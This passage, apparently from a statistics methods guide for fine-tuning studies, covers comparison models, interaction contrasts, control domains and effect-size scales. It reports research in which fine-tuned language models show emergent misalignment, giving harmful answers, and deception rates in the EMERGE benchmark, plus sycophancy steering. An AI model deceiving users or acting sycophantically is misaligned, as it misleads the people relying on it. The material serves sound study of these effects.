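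| Llama, 3 to 4 billion | 1.02 | 0.68 | Hermes 1.02, Nemotron 1.72 |

None of the general models beat its base, so ordinary post-training does not seem to produce this ability by accident. This is weaker evidence than a matched pair would give, because the downloaded models differ from Oh and Gobet's in data, format and amount of training, and some started from a different version of the base model.

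The Socrates scores suggest that format matters a lot. A score of 15.07 means that the model typically gave the participants' actual choices a probability below one in a million. Not knowing how people behave can't explain that, because guessing does far better. Oh and Gobet attribute the failure to Socrates having learned to predict how a type of person responds to a survey experiment, not what one participant does next. Socrates probably also learned a different answer format. If so, some of the gain from Psych-101 may come from learning the format of its transcripts. A matched comparison model could train on the same transcripts with the choices shuffled, which would keep the format but remove the human behaviour. Oh and Gobet have other evidence that their models use the content, because hiding what participants saw and what feedback they got removed about three quarters of the learned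 information.

The study also measured the effects of training outside psychology, but only for its own models, not for a comparison model. Arithmetic scores fell significantly in six of eight models, by as much as 25 points. Without a comparison model's arithmetic scores, we can't tell whether the psychology data caused the decline or whether any long training without arithmetic would have done the same.

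The ethics results need even more care. The smallest Qwen model gained 13 points on average over five ethics tests, but most of that came from a 56-point gain on the virtue test. It gained between 0 and 6 points on each of the other four, an average of about 2. On the same virtue test, one Llama model gained 20 points and a larger one lost 16. Oh and Gobet report the effect and decline to interpret it, which seems right. The Qwen model's jump on the virtue test could come from a new answering habit, such as preferring one label, rather than a moral benefit of studying human choices, and a comparison model might well have shown the same jump.

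### Two opposed training sets

Researchers who expect a change in a particular direction can train the second model on data they expect to push it in the opposite direction. Terry (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*. Every training example paired a question about the model's favourite sports team with a team as the answer. One set had 98 examples with teams from coastal US states, and the other had 99 with teams from the American South. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative.

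Terry tested the models on nine political questions, fixed in advance, on subjects such as abortion, gun rights and immigration. The models answered each with a rating from 0 to 9, and Terry recorded the probabilities of the five most likely answers. The base model put over 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned models spread their probability much more widely, and on some questions the centre of the distribution moved by several points. But the two models' answers mostly shifted in the same direction. Both became more supportive of gun rights, a conservative position, and of abortion, a liberal one. Both often rated their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, while the base model's rating was 5.

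With only the coastal model, the lower support for ICE and the higher support for abortion would have seemed to partly confirm the hypothesis. The southern model's results show that the teams' region was probably not the reason. Something the two training sets had in common must have moved both models. Nine questions and one training run per model are too few to rule out a small regional effect, but there is no sign of a large one.

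Terry offers three explanations, which could all be partly true. The models may have learned to voice opinions in general, since every training answer states a preference and the base model normally denies having any. Something about sports may have contributed. Or the models may have become less coherent, so that the wider spread is mostly noise. When Terry asked the models to explain their more extreme ratings, some answers contradicted the rating and others made no sense, such as "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection" for a rating on abortion.

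Noise could also look like a change of opinion. The base model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 with near certainty, so any disturbance could only lower the average. The change on ICE is harder to explain as noise, because noise could have moved a rating of 5 in either direction, and both models often gave a 0.

Comparing models trained on opposed sets cancels out the effects of everything the sets share, so it can't show which shared feature caused a behaviour change. That requires a neutral comparison model, which this study lacks. It could be trained on favourite foods instead of teams, which would keep the opinions but remove the sports, or on plain facts about teams, such as their home cities, which would keep the sports but remove the opinions. A control domain is a better check for incoherence, for instance ratings on the same 0-to-9 scale where one number is plainly correct.

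A neutral comparison set can be easy to make. For the forum post *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) fine-tuned a version of GPT on harmless but scatological answers written by Claude 4 Sonnet, and the model then gave some harmful answers to other questions. A commenter asked how much of this came from fine-tuning alone. Bostock replaced the scatological answers with Claude's normal answers to the same questions and repeated the training with the same settings. The model trained on ordinary answers produced fewer harmful outputs, so the scatological content, or something that came with it, made a difference.

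As Bostock pointed out, the scatological model may also have received more fine-tuning, in a sense, because its loss had further to fall, even though the settings were identical. The scatological answers started with a loss of about 6 nats, against about 3 for the ordinary ones, and both runs ended near 1 nat. The loss measures how improbable the training text is under the model, and the starting values correspond to perplexities of about 400 and 20.

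A researcher can address this by making the comparison answers equally surprising but free of the ingredient. A follow-up post, *will non dual crap cause emergent misalignment*, comes close to such a test. It tried another odd but harmless style of answer and found no emergent misalignment, which is some evidence that strangeness alone is not enough to cause it. A firmer test would require measuring the model's loss on both sets of answers before training and rewriting the comparison answers until the two losses are about equal.

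## Testing whether the two domains changed by different amounts

Once the tax firm has its scores, it will probably test each domain separately. Suppose it wrote 12 questions on tax and 12 on history, and marked both models' answers from 0 to 10. In each domain, the changes in score between the two models on each question have a standard deviation of 2.0, so the change on a single question is typically about 2 points from the average change. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, or 2.0/√12 = 0.58. The firm can divide the average change by its standard error to get a t statistic, then convert that into a p-value.

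| | Mean change | Standard error | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 1.5 | 0.58 | 2.60 | 0.025 |
| History | 0.8 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.19 |
| Tax minus history (interaction contrast) | 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

Selectivity depends on how the two gains compare with each other, which is tested in the last row. The 95% confidence interval for the contrast runs from −0.99 to 2.39, so the tax gain could be more than two points larger than the history gain, the same size, or almost a point smaller. The tax gain is statistically significant by the usual standard (p below 0.05) and the history gain is not, but those two tests only compare each gain with zero. The firm can't conclude from them that the change is confined to tax.

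In *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, Gelman and Stern (2006) argued that two effects can have p-values that look far apart without differing significantly, and that this isn't limited to p-values just either side of 0.05. The blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p = 0.005, which most researchers consider strong evidence, with p = 0.2, which most would ignore. The two estimates lie 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If they come from identical experiments, the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large as either one's own, so the difference is only about 1.1 times its standard error (p ≈ 0.28).

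### How often separate tests disagree by chance

Medical researchers make the same mistake when they test the change from baseline separately in the treated group and the control group. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, calculated how often this produces a false difference. Let $P$ be the power of each test, which is the probability that it gives a significant result. If both groups truly change by the same amount, the probability that exactly one test is significant is

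$$P(1-P) + (1-P)P = 2P(1-P).$$

When two groups change by the same amount, a valid test at the 5% level finds a false difference 5% of the time. If each group is tested separately, exactly one test is significant 9.5% of the time when neither group changes, and 50% of the time when each test has 50% power. Bland and Altman also simulated 10,000 trials in which two groups of 30 improved equally, by half a standard deviation. Exactly one of the separate tests was significant in 37.1% of the trials, while a direct comparison of the groups was significant in 4.6%.

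The tax firm's study is close to the worst case. If fine-tuning had raised both scores by 1.15 points, the average of the two observed gains, each test would have had about 44% power. Exactly one test would then be significant in about half of such studies. In about a quarter, it would be the tax test, wrongly suggesting that the gain was confined to tax. Adding control domains makes disagreement between the tests more likely. With three equal groups, the probability of at least one significant and one non-significant result can reach 75%.

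Bland and Altman also reanalysed a real dataset of the same size as the firm's, with 12 kidney patients who had low levels of a protein that limits clotting and 12 who had normal levels. All were measured before and after dialysis. The original researchers found a significant rise in the first group (p < 0.01) but not in the second (p > 0.05). The average rises were nearly equal, at about 0.078 and 0.071, but the second group's results varied more. A direct comparison of the two groups' rises gave p = 0.88.

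A noisy or small set of control questions can therefore make a change look selective when it isn't. With 100 training-domain questions and 12 control questions, a researcher will often find a significant gain only in the training domain, even if fine-tuning improved both domains equally.

Separate tests can also miss a real difference. If the tax score had risen by 1.0 and the history score had fallen by 1.0, neither change would be significant (p = 0.11 for each), but the contrast of 2.0 points would be (p = 0.023). *Are differences between groups different at different occasions?* (Leppink, O’Sullivan and Winston, 2017) gives a similar constructed example from medical education. Two groups of trainees did not differ significantly either right after training (p = 0.91) or a week later (p = 0.17), but the difference between them changed significantly over the week (p = 0.04).

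### How common the error is

Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals. In 157 of them, the researchers had a reason to compare two effects. They tested the difference correctly in 78 articles, but in the other 79 they made the error, at least once, of testing each effect separately instead. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues also checked 120 articles on cells and molecules and found at least 25 with the error and none with the correct test. In one typical form of the error, which resembles a claim of domain selectivity, researchers find that damage to one brain area significantly impairs memory, find no significant effect of damage to neighbouring areas, and conclude that the first area has a special role.

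Studies of sex differences have the same problem. Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney (2021), in *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, found 92 articles whose design allowed a test of whether a treatment or other factor affected males and females differently. Only 27 of these (29%) reported such a test. Of the 53 articles that claimed the sexes responded differently, 16 supported the claim with a significant interaction.

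More recent work has not done better. Olivier, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences*, examined 200 articles that announced such an effect in the title:

- 48 (24%) supported the title with an appropriate test.
- 111 (55.5%) tested each sex separately and treated the different p-values as a difference between the sexes.
- 18 (9%) reported that the interaction was not significant and kept the claim in the title anyway.

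Highly ranked journals did no better than the others. Olivier and colleagues point out that a single model including both sexes has the most power to detect the main effect and can also test whether the effect differs between the sexes. But the researchers in one article said they had analysed the sexes separately "to retain adequate statistical power".

A conclusion drawn without the direct test may still be true. Olivier and colleagues cite a reanalysis of clinical trials in which 27 of 66 claimed sex differences were significant when tested directly. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues thought the missing test would clearly have been significant in about a third of the faulty articles. These surveys don't cover fine-tuning studies, but a reader who finds a significant gain in the training domain and a non-significant one in the control domain has good reason to calculate the contrast between them.

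### The standard error of the interaction contrast

Let $s_T$ and $s_C$ be the standard deviations of the paired changes in the training and control domains, and $n_T$ and $n_C$ the numbers of questions. The variance (the square of the standard error) of each mean change is $s^2/n$. If the researcher wrote the two sets of questions independently, the variances add, even though one mean is subtracted from the other, because an error in either mean adds to the uncertainty of the difference. So

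$$SE(\bar d_T - \bar d_C) = \sqrt{\frac{s_T^2}{n_T} + \frac{s_C^2}{n_C}} = \sqrt{\frac{4}{12} + \frac{4}{12}} = 0.82 .$$

The firm's confidence interval is 0.7 plus or minus 2.07 of these standard errors. The multiplier comes from the t distribution with 22 degrees of freedom, which is the total number of questions in the two domains minus two. If the two standard deviations differ, Welch's t-test adjusts the degrees of freedom.

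When a published study leaves out this calculation, readers can often do it themselves from the two estimates and their 95% intervals, as Altman and Bland (2003) show in *Interaction revisited*. In a large sample, a 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so dividing its width by 3.92 gives the standard error. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

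Altman and Bland give an example from trials of hormone replacement therapy. The treatment reduced the risk of fractures by 33% in women under 60 (p = 0.03) and by 12% in older women (p = 0.22). A test of the difference between the two groups gives p = 0.2, so these results do not establish that the treatment helps only younger women. Altman and Bland warn that the formula for this test applies only to independent estimates, such as those from separate groups of patients.

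Control questions written as twins of training-domain questions are not independent of them. For example, the firm could ask how long a taxpayer has to appeal against a penalty, and then how long an employee has to appeal against a dismissal. The two questions have the same form, and a new answering habit may affect both in the same way. The firm should then subtract the control question's change from the tax question's change within each pair and run a one-sample t-test on the 12 differences. With $n$ pairs and a correlation of $r$ between the twins' changes, the standard error is

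$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_T^2 + s_C^2 - 2r\,s_T s_C}{n}} .$$

With 12 pairs and both standard deviations at 2.0, this simplifies to $0.82\sqrt{1-r}$. The table shows the results for the firm's contrast of 0.7 points.

| Correlation between the twins' changes | Standard error | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | −1.10 to 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | −0.57 to 1.97 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | −0.10 to 1.50 | 0.08 |

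Pairing reduces the degrees of freedom from 22 to 11, which makes the interval slightly wider when the correlation is zero. In this example, the paired interval is narrower than the unpaired one when the correlation is above about 0.11.

How much twins reduce the standard error depends on how strongly their changes in score are correlated. Twins of similar difficulty will have similar scores, but subtracting the base model's score removes most of the effect of difficulty. The changes are correlated only if fine-tuning affects both twins alike, for instance when both questions ask for a list and the model now stops after one item. Researchers should therefore calculate the correlation from their data instead of assuming that twins will make the standard error much smaller.

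A comparison model makes another kind of pairing possible. Let $B$ be the base model's score on a question, $A$ the score of the model trained on the full data, and $A'$ the score of the comparison model. The difference between the two models' paired changes is

$$(A - B) - (A' - B) = A - A' ,$$

so the base model's score cancels out. To estimate the effect of the training content on tax, the firm only has to average $A - A'$ over the tax questions. To test whether this effect is larger on tax than on history, it can calculate $A - A'$ for every question in both domains and apply the formula for independent sets, or for twins, to those values.

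### When a mixed model is worth using

If each question has one score before fine-tuning and one after, a t-test is enough. The same analysis can also be written as a regression:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{after} + \beta_2\,\text{tax} + \beta_3\,(\text{after}\times\text{tax}) + \text{question effect} + \text{noise}.$$

Here "after" is 1 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the base model, and "tax" is 1 for tax questions and 0 for history questions. The coefficient $\beta_3$ is the interaction contrast. This is a simple mixed model, a regression that estimates average effects along with the random variation between questions. With equal numbers of questions and no missing scores, it gives the same answer as the t-test.

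A mixed model is useful when the data have more layers, such as several sampled answers per question, several graders or several training runs. It can also handle missing scores and unequal numbers of answers. The main danger with such data is treating repeated measurements as independent. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, give the example of ten people measured twice. With ten people, a correlation must reach 0.63 to be significant, but an analyst who treats the results as 20 independent observations would require only 0.44.

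The tax firm could make this mistake by sampling ten answers to every question and counting them as independent. In the extreme case, all ten would be identical, and the last nine would add no information. But an analysis that counted 120 independent changes per domain would still reduce the standard error of the contrast from 0.82 to about 0.25, and the same 0.7-point contrast would have a p-value below 0.01.

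A mixed model prevents this only if it allows each question to have its own starting score (a random intercept) and its own change (a random slope). An analyst can easily leave out the slope. Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend mixed models for repeated measurements but caution that they are easy to misuse. In many fine-tuning studies, it is safer to average the scores of the sampled answers to each question and then run the t-test on the averages.

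### Ranking the training domain among many control domains

The standard error of the contrast shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows, so with tens of thousands of questions per domain, even a difference of 0.1 points would be significant. But fine-tuning probably never changes scores on two subjects by exactly the same amount, so a significant difference between tax and history might only show that they are different subjects. A stricter test is whether the tax score changed more than scores on other subjects typically do, which requires many control domains.

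The researcher calculates the mean change in each of $k$ control domains, then counts how many are at least as large as the change in the training domain. If that number is $b$, the one-sided p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{k+1}.$$

If fine-tuning had no special effect on the training domain, that domain would be equally likely to occupy any of the $k+1$ places in the ranking. Suppose the firm tests 19 control subjects and their mean changes range from −0.4 to 1.3 points. The tax gain of 1.5 ranks first out of 20, which gives p = 1/20 = 0.05. If one control subject had gained 1.6, tax would rank second and p would be 2/20 = 0.10.

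With $k$ control domains, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(k+1)$, so a researcher needs at least 19 control domains to reach 0.05, however large the gain in the training domain. If the researcher didn't predict the direction of the change, the test should be two-sided and needs at least 39. Benchmarks that already sort their questions by subject make it easier to find enough domains. MMLU, for example, has 57 subjects, but the model should write out its answers so that the test can detect changes in how it answers.

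Gao and Zhao (2023) study this kind of p-value in detail in *Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Using Internal Negative Controls with An Application to Proteomics*. Their data come from a brain-cell experiment with only one mouse per condition, so they could not compare a protein's change with its normal variation between mice. Instead, they ranked each of 740 proteins from the cell's outer membrane among 2,067 proteins from inside the cell, which the treatment should not have affected.

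A fine-tuning study with a single training run has a similar problem, because it can't measure how much results vary between runs. The ranking helps because any chance events that affect some subjects more than others in a run also spread out the changes in the control domains. The training domain then has to stand out from that variation too.

The ranking is only fair if the training domain would otherwise have behaved like one of the controls. A domain with 12 questions has a noisier average than one with 100, so it is more likely to come first or last by chance. All domains should therefore have about the same number of questions, in the same format. Differences in starting scores can also distort the ranking, because firms often fine-tune on a subject the base model does badly on, and a low score has more room to rise after any kind of training.

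The control domains also have to be different subjects. Nineteen chapters of one history textbook would probably change together, so they would count as little more than one control. Spillover into domains close to the training subject widens the range of control changes and makes the training domain's change look ordinary. Researchers should decide before the test which domains belong in the ranking and report the nearby ones separately.

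### Fitting a distribution to the controls

With fewer than 19 controls, a researcher can assume that the controls' changes follow a bell curve and measure how far the training domain's change lies from their mean. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They steered four models towards risk-taking by adding a vector to the models' activations, then measured how the models answered personality questionnaires and how far they went in two gambling games, in which turning over more cards or inflating a balloon further increases both the reward and the risk. Their controls are eight random vectors of matched strength rather than control domains, but the statistical problem is the same.

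Kocielnik and colleagues express every effect in "control SDs", meaning they divide it by the standard deviation of the effects of eight random control vectors. Ranking an effect among eight controls could never give a p-value below 1/9, or 0.11. They instead require an effect to lie more than 3.5 control SDs from the controls' mean, in the intended direction. A t distribution with seven degrees of freedom goes beyond 3.5 in either direction only 1% of the time. A strict test of one new value would also allow for uncertainty in the controls' mean by multiplying the standard deviation by $\sqrt{1+1/k}$, where $k$ is the number of controls, which would raise the threshold to 3.7.

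Vectors built from descriptions of a risk-loving person moved the questionnaire answers by a median of 6.6 control SDs and the gambling choices by 0.7. Across these vectors and a second group built from broader personality profiles, 31 of 40 tests on the questionnaires passed the threshold, and none of 40 on the games did. The researchers did not test against zero because they had repeated each measurement under 20 conditions, so such a test would have flagged effects as small as a fraction of a card. Control SDs suit this purpose, but they are awkward for comparing effects across studies because their size depends on the controls.

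Drug safety researchers often have dozens of controls. *Evaluating the Impact of Instrumental Variables in Propensity Score Models* (Tian, Pratt and colleagues, 2024) compared patients starting dabigatran with patients starting warfarin, both of which prevent blood clots, on 49 outcomes that neither drug should affect more than the other. An earlier comparison of the same drugs, described in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, included ingrown nails among such outcomes.

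If the comparison were unbiased, the true hazard ratio (the rate of an outcome on dabigatran divided by its rate on warfarin) would be 1 for all 49 outcomes. Before Tian and colleagues adjusted for patient differences, the logarithms of the ratios had a mean of −0.173 and a standard deviation of 0.229. Dabigatran therefore seemed to reduce the rate of a typical unrelated outcome by about 16%. About 95% of such outcomes would have ratios between 0.54 and 1.32, so an apparent 40% reduction in bleeding (a ratio of 0.6) would not have stood out. After adjustment for all recorded patient characteristics, the mean was −0.013 and the standard deviation 0.028. The range narrowed to about 0.93 to 1.04, and a 40% reduction would lie far outside it.

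In a fine-tuning study, the mean of the control changes estimates the global shift, and their spread shows how unevenly training affects unrelated subjects. If $m$ is the mean, $\tau$ the spread of the true control changes and $SE_T$ the standard error of the change in the training domain, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\bar d_T - m}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + SE_T^2}} .$$

The spread of the observed control changes is larger than $\tau$ because each change also includes noise from its own questions. If every domain has the same number of questions and a similar standard deviation, researchers can replace the whole denominator with the standard deviation of the observed control changes, without separating $\tau$ from the question noise.

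Separate estimates of $\tau$ can be very inaccurate when there are few controls. Kocielnik and colleagues first tried a formula of this kind, but on one of the gambling measures their estimate of $\tau$ was exactly zero. That left only the standard error in the denominator, so the method became a test against zero again. They rejected the formula and used the 3.5 threshold instead.

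## Choosing an effect size that can be compared across domains

The tax firm's interaction contrast of 0.7 means that the average tax answer gained 0.7 marks more than the average history answer, on a scale of 0 to 10. Raw changes like these are easy to interpret, and they are often the best effect size when both domains share a marking rule. They are harder to compare when the control test uses different units, such as a pass rate instead of a mark. The same is true when the domains start at different levels, because a one-mark gain from 9 may not mean the same as a one-mark gain from 5.

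### Dividing by a standard deviation

To compare tests with different units, researchers often divide the mean change by a standard deviation. The result is called Cohen's d, and it has several versions that use different standard deviations. Two are common for paired data:

$$d_z = \frac{\bar d}{s_d} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad d_{av} = \frac{\bar d}{(s_0 + s_1)/2} .$$

Here $\bar d$ is the mean paired change, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the paired changes, and $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the standard deviations of the scores before and after fine-tuning.

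In the firm's 12-question example, $d_z$ is 1.5/2.0 = 0.75 for tax and 0.8/2.0 = 0.40 for history. Small samples overestimate d slightly on average, and Hedges' correction removes most of this bias. With 12 pairs there are 11 degrees of freedom, so the firm multiplies each value by

$$1 - \frac{3}{4 \times 11 - 1} = 0.93,$$

which gives 0.70 and 0.37. The correction does nothing about the larger inflation that arises when researchers report only the small studies that reached significance.

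The two versions of the effect size can differ a lot. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives an invented example in which ten people rate two films and prefer one by a single point on average. Dividing that point by the standard deviation of the ratings gives about 1.1, while dividing it by the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two ratings gives a $d_z$ of 1.50. $d_z$ is larger because people who liked one film more than average also tended to like the other, so the differences varied less than the ratings.

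If the scores have the same standard deviation $s$ before and after, and $r$ is the correlation between them across questions, then $s_d = s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$ and

$$d_z = \frac{d_{av}}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}} .$$

When $d_{av}$ is 0.2, $d_z$ is 0.20 at $r = 0.5$, 0.45 at $r = 0.9$ and 1.0 at $r = 0.98$. Two domains with the same raw change and the same spread of scores can therefore have very different values of $d_z$. The firm could create this difference by accident if it averaged ten sampled answers to each tax question but used only one answer to each history question. Averaging removes noise from the tax scores, which raises $r$ and therefore $d_z$, even though the model's behaviour is the same.

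Lakens generally recommends reporting $d_{av}$ or a similar measure, partly because readers can calculate $d_z$ themselves from t and n. $d_z$ is still the right input for calculating how many questions the next study needs. But $d_{av}$ also depends on the choice of questions. If a researcher keeps only questions of medium difficulty, the spread of scores narrows and the same raw change gives a larger $d_{av}$.

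Fine-tuning can also change the spread of marks, for instance if every answer becomes a single sentence and most answers get similar marks. It is then safer to divide by the base model's standard deviation alone, which gives Glass's Δ. To compare domains marked on the same scale, researchers should divide both changes by the same standard deviation, or the comparison will partly reflect the difference between the denominators. Caldwell and Vigotsky (2020), in *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science*, say that scientists must decide which standardised difference suits their study, or whether to report one at all. The tax firm marks both domains out of 10, so it could reasonably report no standardised difference.

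### Points, headroom and odds

A standard deviation can't solve the problem of different starting levels. When answers are simply right or wrong, there are two common alternatives to raw points. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the proportions of correct answers before and after fine-tuning. The change as a share of headroom and the odds ratio are

$$h = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}, \qquad OR = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)} .$$

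The logarithm of the odds ratio is the change in log-odds. Researchers can subtract one domain's change from another's, just as they can with changes in percentage points. The table applies each measure to the same invented results.

| Domain | Before → after | Points | Share of headroom | Odds ratio | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50% → 75% | 25 | 50% | 3.0 | 1.10 |
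| Control | 90% → 95% | 5 | 50% | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| Contrast | | 20 | 0 | | 0.35 |

Measured in percentage points, the change is five times as large in the training domain as in the other domain. Measured as a share of headroom, it shows no selectivity, because the model's error rate halved in both domains. Measured in log-odds, the selectivity is between these two results.

The best scale depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the firm wants to know how many fewer wrong answers its customers will see, it should use points, which give 25 fewer per hundred tax questions and 5 fewer per hundred history questions. If it wants to rule out a global shift, it should use the scale on which that shift would be the same size in both domains. If terse answers remove half of the model's mistakes on any subject, a purely global shift would produce exactly the results in the table, and the 20-point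 contrast would come entirely from the different starting scores. In the earlier notation, the control picks up only a fifth of the shift when it is measured in points ($\lambda = 0.2$), but all of it when it is measured as a share of headroom ($\lambda = 1$). A greater readiness to answer "yes" may act more like a multiplier on the odds, in which case log-odds would be a better scale.

Both alternatives are unreliable near the limits of the scale. If the base model gets 49 of 50 questions right, one more correct answer fills 100% of the headroom. The odds ratio is infinite or undefined when a proportion is exactly 0 or 1, so analysts often add 0.5 to each count of correct and incorrect answers.

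### Contrasts that a change of scale can remove

*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes an imaginary memory experiment in which recall falls more between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another, so forgetting seems faster in that condition. But the probability of recall is only an indicator of how much usable information remains in memory, and nobody knows the exact relation between the two. Loftus drew four plausible curves for it. Forgetting is faster in that condition under two of the curves, equally fast in both conditions under the third, and slower under the fourth.

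*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives a more familiar example. One driver speeds up from 40 to 50 km/h and another from 60 to 70 km/h. Both gain 10 km/h, but over 100 km the first saves 30 minutes and the second about 14. Whether the two increases differ therefore depends on whether the same journeys are measured by speed or by travel time.

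A contrast is removable if some change of scale can make it disappear while keeping all scores in the same order. No such change can remove it if the training-domain score rises and the control score falls, because the scores will still move in opposite directions. The contrast also can't be removed if the two domains swap places. For example, if tax rises from 50% to 75% and history from 60% to 65%, history's change falls within tax's range, so it is smaller on every such scale. Neither condition holds in the table above.

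Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, express this as a rule about sizes. A two-by-two design has three effects: the average change over time, the average gap between the domains, and the interaction, which is the contrast used here. A change of scale can explain away whichever effect is smallest. In the table, the two changes add up to 30 points, the gaps between the domains before and after add up to 60, and the contrast is 20, so the contrast is vulnerable. In the example with history at 60% and 65%, the gaps of +10 and −10 cancel, so the contrast of 20 is no longer the smallest effect and is safe.

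Even a perfect measure does not avoid the problem. Garcia-Marques and colleagues imagine runners who enter a 5 km race early or late and run alone or with a friend. Running with a friend adds one training run a week in both groups. The extra run takes five minutes off the race times of the late entrants, who were training least, but only one minute off those of the early entrants. Similarly, fine-tuning could shorten answers by the same amount in every domain and still raise scores most in the domains where the long answers had contained the most mistakes.

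Few researchers seem to know that a change of scale can remove some interactions. When Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant interactions from one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, they classed only four as interactions that no change of scale could remove, and none of the articles mentioned Loftus's paper. In a questionnaire, only four of 100 participants, mostly psychology students and faculty, recognised a removable interaction. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, a later paper on interactions, lists binary outcomes and bounded scales among the situations where the problem arises. Most scores in fine-tuning studies are binary or bounded.

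The best remedy is to match the difficulty of the materials before the experiment, as Garcia-Marques and colleagues advise. If tax and history scores both start at 50%, and tax rises to 75% while history rises to 55%, the tax change is larger on every scale, provided the starting scores really are equal. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such patterns borderline, because they depend on an exact equality that no significance test can establish. A control score that does not move at all, the result most researchers hope for, is borderline for the same reason.

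### Headroom in the EMERGE benchmark

In the emergent-misalignment benchmark EMERGE, behaviours start at very different rates, so Domingues and colleagues report every change as a share of headroom. If $r_b(M)$ is the rate of behaviour $b$ in the base model and $r_b(M')$ the rate in the fine-tuned model, the shift is

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(M') - r_b(M)}{1 - r_b(M)} .$$

Headroom here means how much worse a behaviour could get. Domingues and colleagues caution that the deception results should be read carefully, because deception's high base rates, about 40% to 70%, left much less headroom than other behaviours had. They also publish the base rates and raw changes, which show how much the formula matters. The figures below are averages over the 13 harmful training sets.

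| Model and behaviour | Base rate | Change in points | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B, dangerous content | 9.7% | 58.1 | 0.643 |
| Ministral-3-14B, deception | 57.8% | 27.3 | 0.641 |
| Gemma-3-12B, deception | 40.1% | 35.3 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-4-31B, deception | 70.3% | 12.3 | 0.425 |

Ministral's shifts on dangerous content and deception look identical as shares of headroom, but the dangerous content shift is more than twice as large in points. The difference is larger still in odds, which rose roughly 20-fold for dangerous content and roughly 4-fold for deception. The order of the models also depends on the measure, since Ministral has the largest deception shift as a share of headroom but Gemma-3-12B has the largest in points. Gemma-4-31B hardly changed on most other behaviours, and its deception shift of 0.425 of headroom comes from a rise of only 12 points.

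The formula also treats improvements oddly, because it divides a fall by the room above the base rate. When a behaviour stops completely, the shift takes its lowest possible value, $-r_b(M)/(1-r_b(M))$. That value is −2.37 for a model that deceived 70.3% of the time, but only −0.05 for a behaviour that started at 5%. Researchers who expect some scores to fall can divide those falls by the room below the base rate instead, as long as they state the rule in advance.

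### Why ratios break down

Another tempting measure is the change in the target divided by the change in the control. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used one to test whether sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and excessive praise can be changed separately. They steered language models towards or away from each behaviour, one layer at a time, and calculated

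$$s = \frac{\text{change in the target behaviour}}{\max(1\text{ point},\ \text{largest change in another behaviour})} ,$$

ignoring the signs of the changes. The one-point floor in the denominator stops a tiny side effect from producing an enormous ratio. The table shows what it does. In the first three rows, the changes are averages over all layers, and the ratios are calculated from those averages.

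| Model and behaviour steered | Target change (points) | Largest other change (points) | Ratio without floor | Ratio with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 8B, praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 30B, sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen 4B, praise | 3.86 | 0.00 | undefined | 3.9 |
| Qwen 30B, sycophantic agreement, harder questions | 4.5 | 0.2 | 22.5 | 4.5 |

Without the floor, the two smallest results would rank as the most selective. In the last row, a side effect of 0.4 points instead of 0.2 would halve the ratio to about 11, although the difference is too small to matter. With the floor, the ratio in the last two rows equals the target change in points. Vennemeyer and colleagues report the average changes themselves instead of averaging the ratios, because a ratio can hide the size of an effect. They also count a layer as selective only if the target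 moves by at least three points and the ratio is at least three.

They still use a ratio without a floor in one place, a test with several turns of conversation. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in to the user 0.26 turns earlier, while steering on genuine agreement made it give in 0.02 turns earlier, which they report as a 13-fold difference. The ratio was only 1.4 on a second measure from the same conversations, the number of times the model changed its stance.

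The tax firm's ratio has the same problem. It is 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9, but the 95% interval for the history change runs from −0.47 to 2.07. With a tax change of 1.5, a true history change of 0.1 would give a ratio of 15, and one of −0.1 would give −15. Whenever the interval for the control change includes zero, the ratio has no finite confidence interval. A good control should barely change, so the ratio is least reliable when the training effect is most selective. Subtraction avoids this problem because a control change close to zero hardly affects the contrast.

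### What to report

Researchers should report the four average scores, the raw changes, and the contrast with its 95% interval. They should then repeat the comparison on a second scale, chosen before they see the results. This scale should be one that can alter which change is larger, such as share of headroom or change in log-odds. Cohen's d with a shared standard deviation is unsuitable because it divides every change by the same number, which keeps them in the same order.

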